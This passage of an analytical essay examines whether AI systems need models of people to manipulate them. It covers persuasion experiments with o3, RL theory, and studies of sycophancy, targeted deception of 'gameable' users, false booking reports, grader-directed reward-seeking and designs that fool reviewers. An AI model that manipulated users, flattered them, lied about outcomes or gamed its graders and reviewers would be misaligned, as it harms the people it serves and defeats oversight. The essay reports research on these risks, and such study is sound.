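A persuader could also win by luck. Suppose it reveals n facts, choosing each at random from the nine, with repeats allowed. Of these nine, two are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference.

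The chance of never revealing a harmful fact is (7/9)<sup>n</sup>. If that happens, every disclosure came from the other seven facts. The chance that a particular necessary fact is still missing is then (6/7)<sup>n</sup>, and the chance that both are missing is (5/7)<sup>n</sup>. Subtracting the first chance once for each necessary fact counts the cases where both are missing twice, so the formula adds them back once:

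P(win) = (7/9)<sup>n</sup> [1 − 2(6/7)<sup>n</sup> + (5/7)<sup>n</sup>].

With two disclosures, the chance is 2 in 81, or 2.5%. It peaks at about 7.5% (0.221 × 0.340) with six disclosures. After that, the growing risk of revealing a harmful fact outweighs the better chance of revealing both necessary ones.

The formula is slightly too strict because it assumes that revealing even one harmful fact makes the persuader lose. When two proposals tie, the program keeps its current choice. If the persuader in the example has already moved the program to A, one fact in favour of B only produces a tie, and the program stays with A. Allowing for this raises the chance of winning with six random disclosures to at least 11%. Moore and colleagues used a round 10% as the baseline in the first experiment.

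### Results against the program

When persuaders could not see the target's knowledge and values, o3 won 6% of its games and humans won 29%. When they could, o3 won 65% and humans won 22%. Each figure came from about 200 games. The human results came from 124 people in an earlier version of the study.

When the states were hidden, o3 revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game and asked the target 4.7 questions about what it knew or valued. Humans revealed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. Moore and colleagues conclude that people investigated the target before choosing what to tell it, while o3 revealed facts more or less indiscriminately.

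When o3 could see the target's knowledge and values, it may not have needed to understand the target's mind to reach 65%. A persuader can win the game in the table by mentioning whatever the target would like about A and dislike about C, and never mentioning B. This only requires matching the target's preferences to a list of facts, without working out how each disclosure would change the target's beliefs. A persuader can't do this when the preferences are hidden, which is why Moore and colleagues rest their case on that condition.

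Human scores are harder to interpret. People did no better when they could see the target's knowledge and values, although this information made the game much easier for o3. Some people won every game and others never won. Players may have to track up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants had trouble with the instructions. The human score of 29% shows that some people can plan this way, but it probably understates how well people do it in ordinary life.

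### Human targets

In the second experiment, people played the target. The researchers assigned them values, such as liking safety and disliking speed, and offered a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third experiment, targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a short survey. When the target's state was shown, the persuader could see the survey answers.

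| Target | Target's state | o3 won | Humans won | Games (o3, humans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% | about 200 each |
| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% | about 200 each |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 43, 44 |
| Person with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% | 35, 62 |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 23, 57 |
| Person with own values | Shown | 94% | 54% | 18, 48 |

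o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant when the target's state was shown (p = 0.005 with assigned values and p = 0.013 with people's own). When it was hidden, o3's lead could easily be due to chance. But o3 clearly beat random disclosure in both hidden conditions, which it had failed to do against the program.

It did so while asking hardly any questions. When the target's state was hidden, o3 asked an average of 0.4 questions and revealed 4.4 facts per game in the second experiment, and asked 0.6 and revealed 5.1 in the third. Human persuaders also asked far fewer questions than they had asked the program, so they too may have reasoned less about the target's mind when they could succeed without doing so.

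### Why people were easier to persuade

The researchers calculated what the program would have chosen if it had received the same facts as each human target. With assigned values and hidden states, o3 persuaded 51% of the people but would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. The figures for human persuaders were 34% and 2%. Most of these successes therefore came from something other than revealing the right facts.

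Ties explain some of the difference. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its earlier favourite, whereas a person could agree to the persuader's choice without apparently losing anything. In 19% of games, human targets with assigned values chose a proposal that was better for them than the program's choice would have been, and they almost never chose a worse one. So o3's success in the second experiment doesn't seem to depend on people making mistakes. The instructions also told targets to listen to the other player when choosing, which probably made them more receptive.

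People also volunteered information. A target who asks which option is best for the environment reveals something she values without the persuader having to ask. This could help o3 in particular, since it was good at choosing facts once it knew the target's preferences. But it can't be the whole explanation, because if o3 had used this information to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the program too.

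o3 also made arguments that the program would have ignored. In one conversation about school lunches, the target favoured a plan with more choice. o3 replied that the extra options would waste 15% to 20% of the food and cancel most of the savings, a figure that appears nowhere in the game. When the target objected that the plan was good for animals and for student choice, o3 said that too many options lead children to choose less healthy food. The target wavered and eventually agreed to o3's proposal.

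o3 was using live feedback here, since it answered each objection as it came up. Counting its questions therefore understates how much it adapted. But it needed to know little about this particular person beyond which plan they preferred, and the argument about waste would suit almost anyone who preferred that plan. The experiments support the idea that o3 persuaded people mainly with generic arguments, though they don't show that its replies would have worked as well if it had ignored what people said.

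Moore and colleagues' analysis gives little support to their suggestion that people tolerated, or were even persuaded by, the volume of information, as in the large political experiments. Games with more disclosures were not significantly more successful, and in the second experiment longer messages were associated with less success. However, o3's messages averaged about 250 characters and people's about 90, so the effect of length is hard to separate from other differences between o3 and people.

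### The excluded games

The results with human targets depend heavily on which games the researchers counted. Each target chose a proposal before the conversation, and the researchers excluded the game if that choice was not the best one according to the target's assigned or estimated values. This left 184 of 366 completed games in the second experiment. In the third, it left 146 of 370, and only 41 of the 166 that o3 played.

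o3 can't have caused these exclusions, because the targets made their first choice before it sent a message. But they reveal how hard it was to model the targets. The survey-based estimate of people's values correctly predicted their first choice in only 39% of games, when guessing among three proposals would give about 33%. Some people may have misread the proposals, and a few survey answers may be too crude a guide to what someone cares about.

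The exclusions probably exaggerate how useful the survey answers were to o3, because they left only people whose choices the survey had predicted. Among those people, o3 won 10 of 23 games (43%) without seeing the answers and 17 of 18 (94%) after seeing them, which multiplied its odds of winning by about 22. When the excluded games are counted, seeing the answers multiplied the odds by only about 1.8, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.13).

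An accurate model of the target therefore seems valuable, and an inaccurate one much less so. The clearest evidence for an accurate model's value is still o3's jump from 6% to 65% against the program, whose values o3 could see exactly.

Putting the excluded games back doesn't weaken o3's lead over human persuaders. Its lead when the target's state was shown remained significant in both experiments, and its lead when the state was hidden became significant in the third experiment (p = 0.007). But some targets in the restored games may have preferred the persuader's proposal from the start, so some of the extra wins may have involved no persuasion.

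### Failing to ask, or failing to understand

o3 might have lost to the program for reasons that have little to do with understanding minds. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it could be poor at planning several steps ahead or at keeping track of what it has learned, or unprepared for a partner that never volunteers anything. A language model that has learned mostly from cooperative conversation rarely meets such a partner.

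The earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), gives some support to these explanations. It tested o1-preview, an older OpenAI model that also reasons at length before replying. When the target's state was hidden, the model revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people, and it seldom asked about everything it needed to know. In about an eighth of these games, it revealed so much that it could no longer win.

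The researchers then hinted to o1-preview that it might want to ask questions, but its results didn't improve. When they showed it an example of a perfectly played game, its success rate rose from 20% to 60%. When it had to choose its moves from a fixed menu of questions and disclosures, the rate rose to 80%, about as high as when it could see the target's state. Each variation used only 20 games, but the improvements are large.

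So o1-preview could use the answers well once it had asked for them. Moore and colleagues reply that knowing what to ask is an essential part of theory of mind, because it requires realising that the target may know and want different things. The example game also showed the winning plan, so it may have supplied what the model lacked. The results don't show whether o1-preview had no causal understanding of the target or had it but didn't use it without prompting.

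Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested for causal understanding more directly in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They asked GPT-4o whether a man would take fruit from a nearby box or a basket across the room, given what he liked and what he believed each contained. Its predictions agreed best with a model that combined his beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking. They then turned every case into an equivalent choice between a film starting in five minutes and one starting in 90. If GPT-4o had been applying one general theory of behaviour, its answers in the two settings should have matched closely, but its predictions correlated at only 0.48 and its guesses about what the man liked at 0.18.

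Part of the mismatch could be reasonable, since waiting 85 minutes for a film is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps, but that doesn't easily explain why the guesses about desires differed so much. However, the researchers tested GPT-4o in November 2024, and it was an old model by 2026.

### Newer models

o3 dates from April 2025. A test with newer models gives a different picture of planning, although it involves no conversation. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models the task of producing particular beliefs in simulated characters by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model can let him see it there, send him out and then move the machine. Harder tasks involved several beliefs at once, or beliefs about what another character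 believed.

For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the beliefs had already formed and asked the model who believed what. The table shows the results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
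| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

For three of the four models, the ability to say what people believe poorly predicted the ability to change those beliefs. GPT-5 was the exception, and it was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, who used a click-and-drag version of the game. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) reports a similar gap between performance on story-based tests and in live interaction.

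All the models, like the people, produced true beliefs more easily than false ones. Slater and colleagues take this as a good sign for safety, but the difference was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other leading models. They also found that models' success varied more than people's when the setting of the same task changed, for example from a hotel to a military base. Some of the models' success may therefore come from shortcuts or familiar wording.

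GPT-5's success weakens the view that language models can't plan to change beliefs, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 would beat the program in MindGames with hidden states. Slater's characters went wherever GPT-5 sent them and believed what they saw, so it could work out their beliefs from its own actions. It didn't have to find out what a listener already knew or wanted, which was the part of MindGames that o3 failed.

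Other researchers are trying to build that ability into models. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) adds explicit reasoning about the user's mental states to persuasive agents. In *Playing Along* (2026), a model learns to protect information by working out what an attacker believes and steering those beliefs away from the truth. If such systems persuaded people no better than o3 did with generic arguments, understanding the listener better would add little in ordinary conversation. Researchers could test this by running the same language model with and without the added reasoning, giving both versions the same facts and message limit, and trying each on the program and on people.

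## Whether learning from reactions produces a model anyway

A system that reliably adjusts to people must contain some information about how they respond. One could therefore object that feedback never replaces a model of people, because learning from feedback is just a slow way to build one. If a fortune teller stops mentioning travel because it bores her clients, she has learned something about clients, and so has a program that drops the subject for the same reason.

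*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites an opposing view from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine that can keep looking at its surroundings doesn't need to store a description of them. On this view, a cold reader has little reason to predict a client's reaction when he can make a remark and watch her face.

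Both views can be partly right, because feedback can produce models of very different sizes. The rule "mention money before travel" is information about people, but it is far less useful to a manipulator than knowing why a particular client is worried about money.

### Learning what pays and learning what happens next

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. Model-free methods learn which actions earn reward in which situations, while model-based methods learn to predict what each action leads to and plan by comparing the predictions.

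Suppose a gym uses a program to answer members who want to cancel. A simple model-free program keeps one number for each combination of complaint and reply, and updates it after every conversation:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r − Q(s, a)].

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated payoff of reply a to complaint s, and r is 1 if the member stays and 0 if she leaves. The learning rate α, say 0.1, determines how far one result moves the estimate. If the estimate for offering a discount to someone who complains about the price is 0.30, it rises to 0.37 when the member stays and falls to 0.27 when she leaves. The program mostly gives the reply with the highest estimate. For longer conversations, the rule also counts the estimated value of the next situation, so that an early reply gets credit for a later success.

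A model-based program might instead learn that 40% of members who hear about the discount ask how long it lasts, and that half of those then stay. If the gym later wants members to bring a friend, the model-free program has to learn new numbers from scratch. The model-based program can use what it has already learned about members' reactions to look for a sequence of replies that leads to the new result.

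Even so, the model-free program makes a prediction. The figure 0.37 is its estimate of how likely a member with this complaint is to stay if she hears about a discount. That fits Albrecht and Stone's definition of a model as a function that predicts something about another party. A program that stored only a ranking of replies would record that the discount works better than a free month, but not how often either works.

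Model-free training can also produce more than a table of payoffs. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a neural network that learned by model-free methods to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network formed internal plans that predicted the long-term effects of its moves, and when the researchers altered those plans, its moves changed too. So knowing that a system's training was model-free isn't enough to conclude that the system contains no model.

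### What the good regulator theorem proves

A theorem from 1970 seems to support the objection. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system whose events s occur with fixed probabilities and a regulator that answers each event with an action r, possibly chosen at random. The two together determine an outcome z = ψ(r, s). The regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes,

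H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Entropy measures unpredictability and is zero when the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h: S → R from the system's events to its own actions, so it always responds to the same event with the same action.

The proof starts by supposing that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to one event with two actions that lead to different outcomes. Using the action with the more common outcome more often would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the actions it uses for one event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one without changing the outcomes. This leaves a rule with one action per event, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

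Richens and colleagues object that this rule could prescribe the same action for every event. If one remark keeps every client talking, the simplest optimal cold reader makes that remark to everyone and needs no information about how clients differ. The definition of success is also odd. It requires only that outcomes be predictable, so a salesman so rude that every customer hangs up counts as successful, because the entropy of the outcome is zero. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the result "pretty neat" but leaves aside what counts as a model, the point in dispute. The mathematics shows that an optimal regulator doesn't need to act at random, but not that a successful manipulator must be able to predict anyone.

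Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper also distinguishes regulators that respond to errors from those that respond to the causes of errors, which is more useful for thinking about manipulation. A centre in a cow's brain generates heat only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in its skin detect cold air, so its body can warm up before the blood temperature falls. Similarly, a cold reader who relies on a client's frown corrects himself only after making a mistake that he could have avoided by noticing her black dress. Feedback alone is therefore a poor substitute for a model when a single bad guess makes the target leave.

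### When an agent must contain a model

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. In their 2025 theorem, "world model" means an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This is a narrow use of the term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use it for anything from video generators to learned simulators.

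The agent receives goals such as "reach this state, then that one", with up to n steps. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. An observer can then use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate of each probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an action works half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1 can handle goals of only two steps, the error could be as large as 0.75, which makes the estimate worthless. The maximum error falls to about 0.11 with 51 steps and about 0.03 with 501 steps.

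The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose the agent can repeatedly offer a visitor coffee, and the observer wants to know how often the visitor accepts. The observer lets the agent aim for at most three acceptances in ten offers or for at least four. A competent agent will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. The observer can then move the dividing line, note where the choice switches, and estimate the acceptance rate without looking inside the agent.

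In experiments with an artificial environment of 20 states, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model on average, and accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem guarantees only an implicit model, meaning that the agent's policy contains this information but the agent may not use it to plan. Richens and colleagues also prove that the guarantee does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent's choices reveal at most which action is more likely to work, without usefully narrowing down how likely it is to work.

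### How a narrow manipulator escapes the theorem

Many manipulators fall outside the theorem because they break one or more of its assumptions.

| Assumption | Manipulator that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The agent can pursue many different goals | Wants only a payment, or only a click |
| Some goals take many steps | Sends one message and counts the replies |
| The agent does nearly as well as possible | Loses most of the people a skilled manipulator would persuade |
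| Every state is reachable from every other | Deals with people who can't forget that they have recognised a scam |
| The agent sees the whole state of its environment | Can't see what the target believes |

The last objection is the weakest, because *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents than the original theorem required.

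The theorem mostly doesn't apply to Runner's mail-order business, which had one goal and sent a standard sequence of letters. An AI assistant that could get people to do whatever its operator asked, through long conversations, would come much closer to meeting the conditions. Even then, the theorem would guarantee only a model of the states in the assistant's environment. If those states consist of messages and payments, the assistant must contain information about which messages lead to payments, but not necessarily about people's beliefs or desires. It might still need to represent something equivalent to beliefs to predict a long conversation well, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

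### How many trials it takes

An agent that learns from reactions has to pay for its information with trials. Suppose a sender has two messages, one that succeeds with 5% of people and one that succeeds with 6%, and doesn't know which is better. He wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and only a 5% chance of finding one if the messages are in fact equally good. The number of people he needs for each message is roughly

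n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))]² / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²,

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two success rates and m is their average. This comes to about 8,000 people per message. If the rates were 20% and 60%, about two dozen would be enough. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving a small difference roughly quadruples the number of people.

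A fortune teller who sees eight clients a day, 250 days a year, would need eight years to tell which of two opening lines works better if one works 5% of the time and the other 6%. If the lines worked 20% and 60% of the time, she would need about six days. A business that sends millions of letters can detect the smaller difference in a single mailing.

A manipulator can accept less certainty than a statistician. After 500 people per message, the better one would already be ahead about three times in four, and choosing the wrong one would lose only one success in every 100 people. But building a persuasive message from many small improvements requires getting most of them right, and testing them all takes many people. Comparing 100 candidate messages at 8,000 people each would take 800,000 people, while a writer who knows enough about people to reject 95 of the candidates untried would need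 only 40,000. Finding small improvements therefore requires either a very large number of targets or prior knowledge.

Frequent reactions help because each person provides more than one result. A target pays at most once, but she may react fifty times in an hour's conversation. If she responds warmly to 60% of remarks about her family and 20% of remarks about her job, one long conversation with about two dozen remarks on each topic could be enough to detect the difference. As in cold reading, though, reactions are less informative when they aren't independent. Her warmth may also have little to do with whether she will pay.

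### Training chatbots on users' approval

Companies that run chatbots have enough users to learn from very rare reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot partly on the hearts that users can add to its messages. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. They first trained a separate model to predict how likely a message was to get a heart, then rewarded the chatbot for messages that scored high, as well as for being helpful and safe.

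In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received them 28% more often. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% would take about 230,000 messages per version, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The version that received more hearts scored worse for helpfulness.

The prediction model is an explicit human model because it represents users' likely responses separately from the chatbot. But the researchers used it during training, and the finished chatbot works without it, so the chatbot is left with an implicit human model. Hackenburg's reward model, by contrast, helped select replies during the conversation.

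The chatbot could learn very crude patterns. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and when training gave those hearts too much weight, the chatbot began to add lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" It could learn that goodbyes went along with approval without a model of why they did.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update to the GPT-4o model, completed on 25 April, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

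The same reactions also misled the people who reviewed the update. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and most other tests looked good. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no specific test for sycophancy, released the update anyway. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI made several changes at once and its account is an early assessment, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. If the ratings did contribute, the model didn't need to learn about individual users, because agreement pleases many people. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

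### Learning which users to target

Training on approval can also lead a model to treat some people differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. It is a small language model that already had safety training. In one setting, users told an AI therapist about a problem such as gambling or smoking. Some, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave high ratings when the therapist encouraged the habit.

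Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It could identify them easily because it had a description of each user, and the gameable ones had traits such as being easily convinced by the therapist. Llama could have learned from its original training what such traits imply.

In two further experiments, half of the users were gameable and identifying them was harder. In one, the only systematic difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the descriptions mentioned gullibility. The researchers had made up the link between liking red and being easy to exploit, so the model could only have learned it from the ratings.

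The other experiment included no descriptions, and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart by what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. The model had learned from earlier users which replies to act on with later ones, much as an experienced fortune teller does.

When a booking system failed, users gave the model low ratings for admitting it, so the model also learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The first model stopped lying about bookings, but began to talk users out of making them.

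It is hard to say whether the model planned any of this. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying to users in the therapy setting, it nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. Williams and colleagues warn that this reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

No real people took part in these experiments. Most of the ratings came from another instance of the same small model, instructed to play the user, and it may have been easier to exploit than people are. The results show that training on approval can produce targeting if some users reward harmful replies, but they don't show how many real users would reward them.

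### Learning what a grader wants

Most reinforcement learning of language models now relies on an automated grader that scores the model's output. A model can earn high scores through habits that happen to score well, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call only the second kind of model "reward-seeking", because it has a representation of the grader.

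To tell the two apart, they changed what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies tasks that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

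| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behaviour depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. A habit wouldn't have changed when only those beliefs changed. This is good evidence for the objection, because training on rewards made the model rely more on a representation of whoever gave the rewards.

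But the beliefs in the experiment were about an automated grader, and the researchers supplied them. The experiment doesn't show that training on users' approval would make a model work out what users want.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explore when reward-seeking should appear, and suggests that more varied training makes it more likely. This is plausible because a habit such as saying goodbye earns reward in only some settings, while finding out what the judge wants helps in all of them. It also fits Richens and colleagues' result that a wide range of goals makes a model unavoidable.

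### Signs of a user model inside language models

Researchers have also looked for models of the user in a language model's internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activity of Llama-2-Chat during conversations. The probes identified the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. But language models wrote these conversations, playing users with assigned attributes.

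Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested a classifier that used only the wording, not the language model's activity, and it reached 92% to 98% accuracy. If a role-played child keeps mentioning homework, a probe may be detecting the word "homework" rather than a conclusion that the user is a child. Garg therefore argues that the accuracy figures neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

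This criticism doesn't address other evidence from Chen and colleagues. They altered the chatbot's internal activity to make the user seem, for example, richer or poorer, and compared its answers. Another language model correctly matched the answers to the kinds of user 93% to 100% of the time. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. Something in the model's activity evidently affects how it treats different users, though that activity could represent a style of conversation rather than a belief about the person.

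Real conversations reveal less than role-played ones. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes on one small model beat simple baselines for most attributes, but their scores were generally below 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers directly asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, its answers were better than always guessing the most common group for only two attributes, gender and English proficiency.

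### An explicit model of changing beliefs

A manipulator would benefit more from knowing how a target's opinion is changing than from knowing her age. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI persuader. Of 84 people, 44 barely changed their opinions. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer to the persuader's side on a 100-point scale. Much of that change came early, and some of it later reversed. If this pattern is common, a persuader who could see these opinions would soon know who was worth more effort.

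The researchers then built a simulated target with an explicit record of its beliefs. For the claim that social media make people stupid, for instance, the record might include a related belief that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each of the persuader's messages into separate arguments. The program raises or lowers the probability of the beliefs each argument concerns, which affects the main opinion. A language model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

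Another language model rated how human each target seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The simulated target with explicit beliefs scored 81, real people scored 80, and an ordinary language model playing the target scored 65. The ordinary model also moved towards a naive persuader, while the target with explicit beliefs moved slightly away. This adds to the doubt about Williams's simulated users, which were also ordinary language models.

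An AI gave the rating, so it is weak evidence that the simulation matches how people actually think. But the comparison suggests that a language model's general knowledge of people doesn't automatically give it a good model of how a person's beliefs change, and that an explicit record helps. Moore and colleagues built their record to study persuasion, but a persuader could consult a similar one to choose its next message.

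### What language models know before any feedback

The language models in these experiments had already learned about people from human writing, so the results can show that feedback directs this knowledge towards a goal, but not how much a system could learn from feedback alone. Even in the experiment with favourite colours, the model could already understand the descriptions and write convincing encouragement, and only had to learn whom to encourage.

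The horse Clever Hans came closer than a language model to learning from feedback alone, as does a program that tests website designs, but both cases depend on a few simple regularities. To test feedback alone in conversation, researchers could give a program a thousand numbered messages in a language it has never encountered and reward it when people keep talking. The program would have to discover by trial and error that people dislike insults, whereas a language model learns this from text before its first conversation.

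## Whether withholding human models would prevent manipulation

Engineers could try to prevent manipulation by building AI systems that know as little as possible about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system can more easily mislead its operators or hide its activities from them if it can infer what mistakes they tend to make and how they will react. *AI Awareness* (2025) makes a similar point by contrasting a dull template scam email with one that an AI with theory of mind could personalise. This may overstate the difference, since one well-chosen email did as well as personalised ones in Heiding's phishing experiment.

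Kumar and Garrabrant also warn that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". Design space here means all the possible versions of a program, arranged so that similar versions are close together. Engineers who aim for one version may build a nearby one by mistake, because of a bug or because they are confused about what they are doing. If the intended version predicts people accurately, a small error in how it uses those predictions could produce a manipulator. A similar error in a program that knows only about puzzles would probably do less harm.

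Human models also make a system's work harder to check. In their main example, an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and people review the design before anyone builds it. With invented numbers, say that 10% of the AI's designs are good, and that reviewers accept 90% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones. Two-thirds of the designs they accept are then good:

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) ≈ 67%.

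If the AI has learned what reviewers look for, half of its bad designs might look convincing. The share of accepted designs that are good would then fall to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45) ≈ 17%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out the human model doesn't completely remove this problem. When reviewers reject a flawed design, engineers change the AI and try again. After several rounds, they may arrive at a version whose flaws the reviewers don't notice, even if the AI contains no information about reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant judge this pressure weaker than pressure within a single version because it acts between versions and acts less often. The difference in information supports this judgment. Choosing one version out of ten conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about what reviewers like, while a million yes-or-no ratings could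 convey up to a million bits.

### Keeping knowledge about people out of the training data

An AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video, as Kumar and Garrabrant point out. Since language models train on human text, more recent proposals would filter it. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Skladany, a law professor, proposes a legal ban on training data from neuroscience and behavioural economics, including research on loss aversion, framing effects and herd behaviour. He calls such bans "datarails". Companies would have to document what they excluded and disclose random samples of their data for inspection.

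Filtering has worked for some other kinds of knowledge. Anthropic used a classifier to find and remove harmful information from training data, then trained new models from scratch. These models had less of the harmful knowledge and were otherwise about as capable. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for information related to biological threats, in which a classifier examines any document containing two or more words from a keyword list. Models trained on the filtered text lacked the targeted knowledge, but they could still use it when someone supplied it in the prompt.

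A fraudster could similarly paste a playbook into the prompt of a model that had never read any psychology. Knowledge about people is also much harder to remove than knowledge about pathogens, because nearly all human writing contains some knowledge about people. A filter can find a paper on loss aversion, but it would have more trouble with the millions of advertisements for offers that end at midnight, or with the arguments, apologies and love letters from which a model can learn how people react. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a way to filter individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but this finer filtering doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues also note that manipulation in internet text can be too subtle to filter out. Skladany concedes that an AI might discover human weaknesses from the way people communicate, though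 he thinks this is no reason to tell it about them.

The ban would also have drawbacks. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls theory of mind "dual-use", because AI systems generally need it to cooperate and communicate with people, and it could help them settle conflicts. A model that had never encountered descriptions of manipulation might also be worse at recognising it in its own drafts or in messages a user asks about.

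A less drastic idea is to let an AI model people only in limited ways. Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, describes a "behaviorist genie" that understands objects and technology but doesn't model human minds in unlimited detail. It compares this AI to the followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about the details of people's minds. But Skinner trained pigeons by rewarding what they did, without a theory of what they were thinking, so an AI that can't represent beliefs might still learn which messages change people's behaviour.

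### Whether reactions can replace what engineers remove

That possibility leads to an argument against relying on ignorance as a safeguard:

1. Manipulation requires information about how people respond.
2. People's reactions can supply that information.
3. A system rewarded for people's responses will learn to use it.
4. Removing human models in advance is therefore not enough while the system still has the feedback channel and the reward.

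Reliable manipulation requires some information about people, but very little can be enough. Garfinkel's random yes-or-no answers contained none, and his subjects still found good advice in them, partly because of the setting he had chosen. A system can manipulate someone by luck, but it can't do so consistently without learning what worked.

Confidence tricks are poor evidence that a manipulator can get the information it needs about people from their reactions, because the playbooks for these tricks already contain so much of it. Clever Hans, the horse, is better evidence, though he learned only one cue. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to exploit users who liked red. This is also better evidence than confidence tricks, though the model already knew a lot about people.

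A system that has to learn everything by trial will also fail often, and its failures may give it away. Let s be the chance that an attempt works, and c the chance that a failed attempt raises the alarm and ends the experiment. If the chances stay the same throughout, the system succeeds before anyone stops it with probability

s / [s + (1 − s)c].

| Chance that an attempt works | Chance that a failure raises the alarm | Chance of success before the alarm |
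|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |
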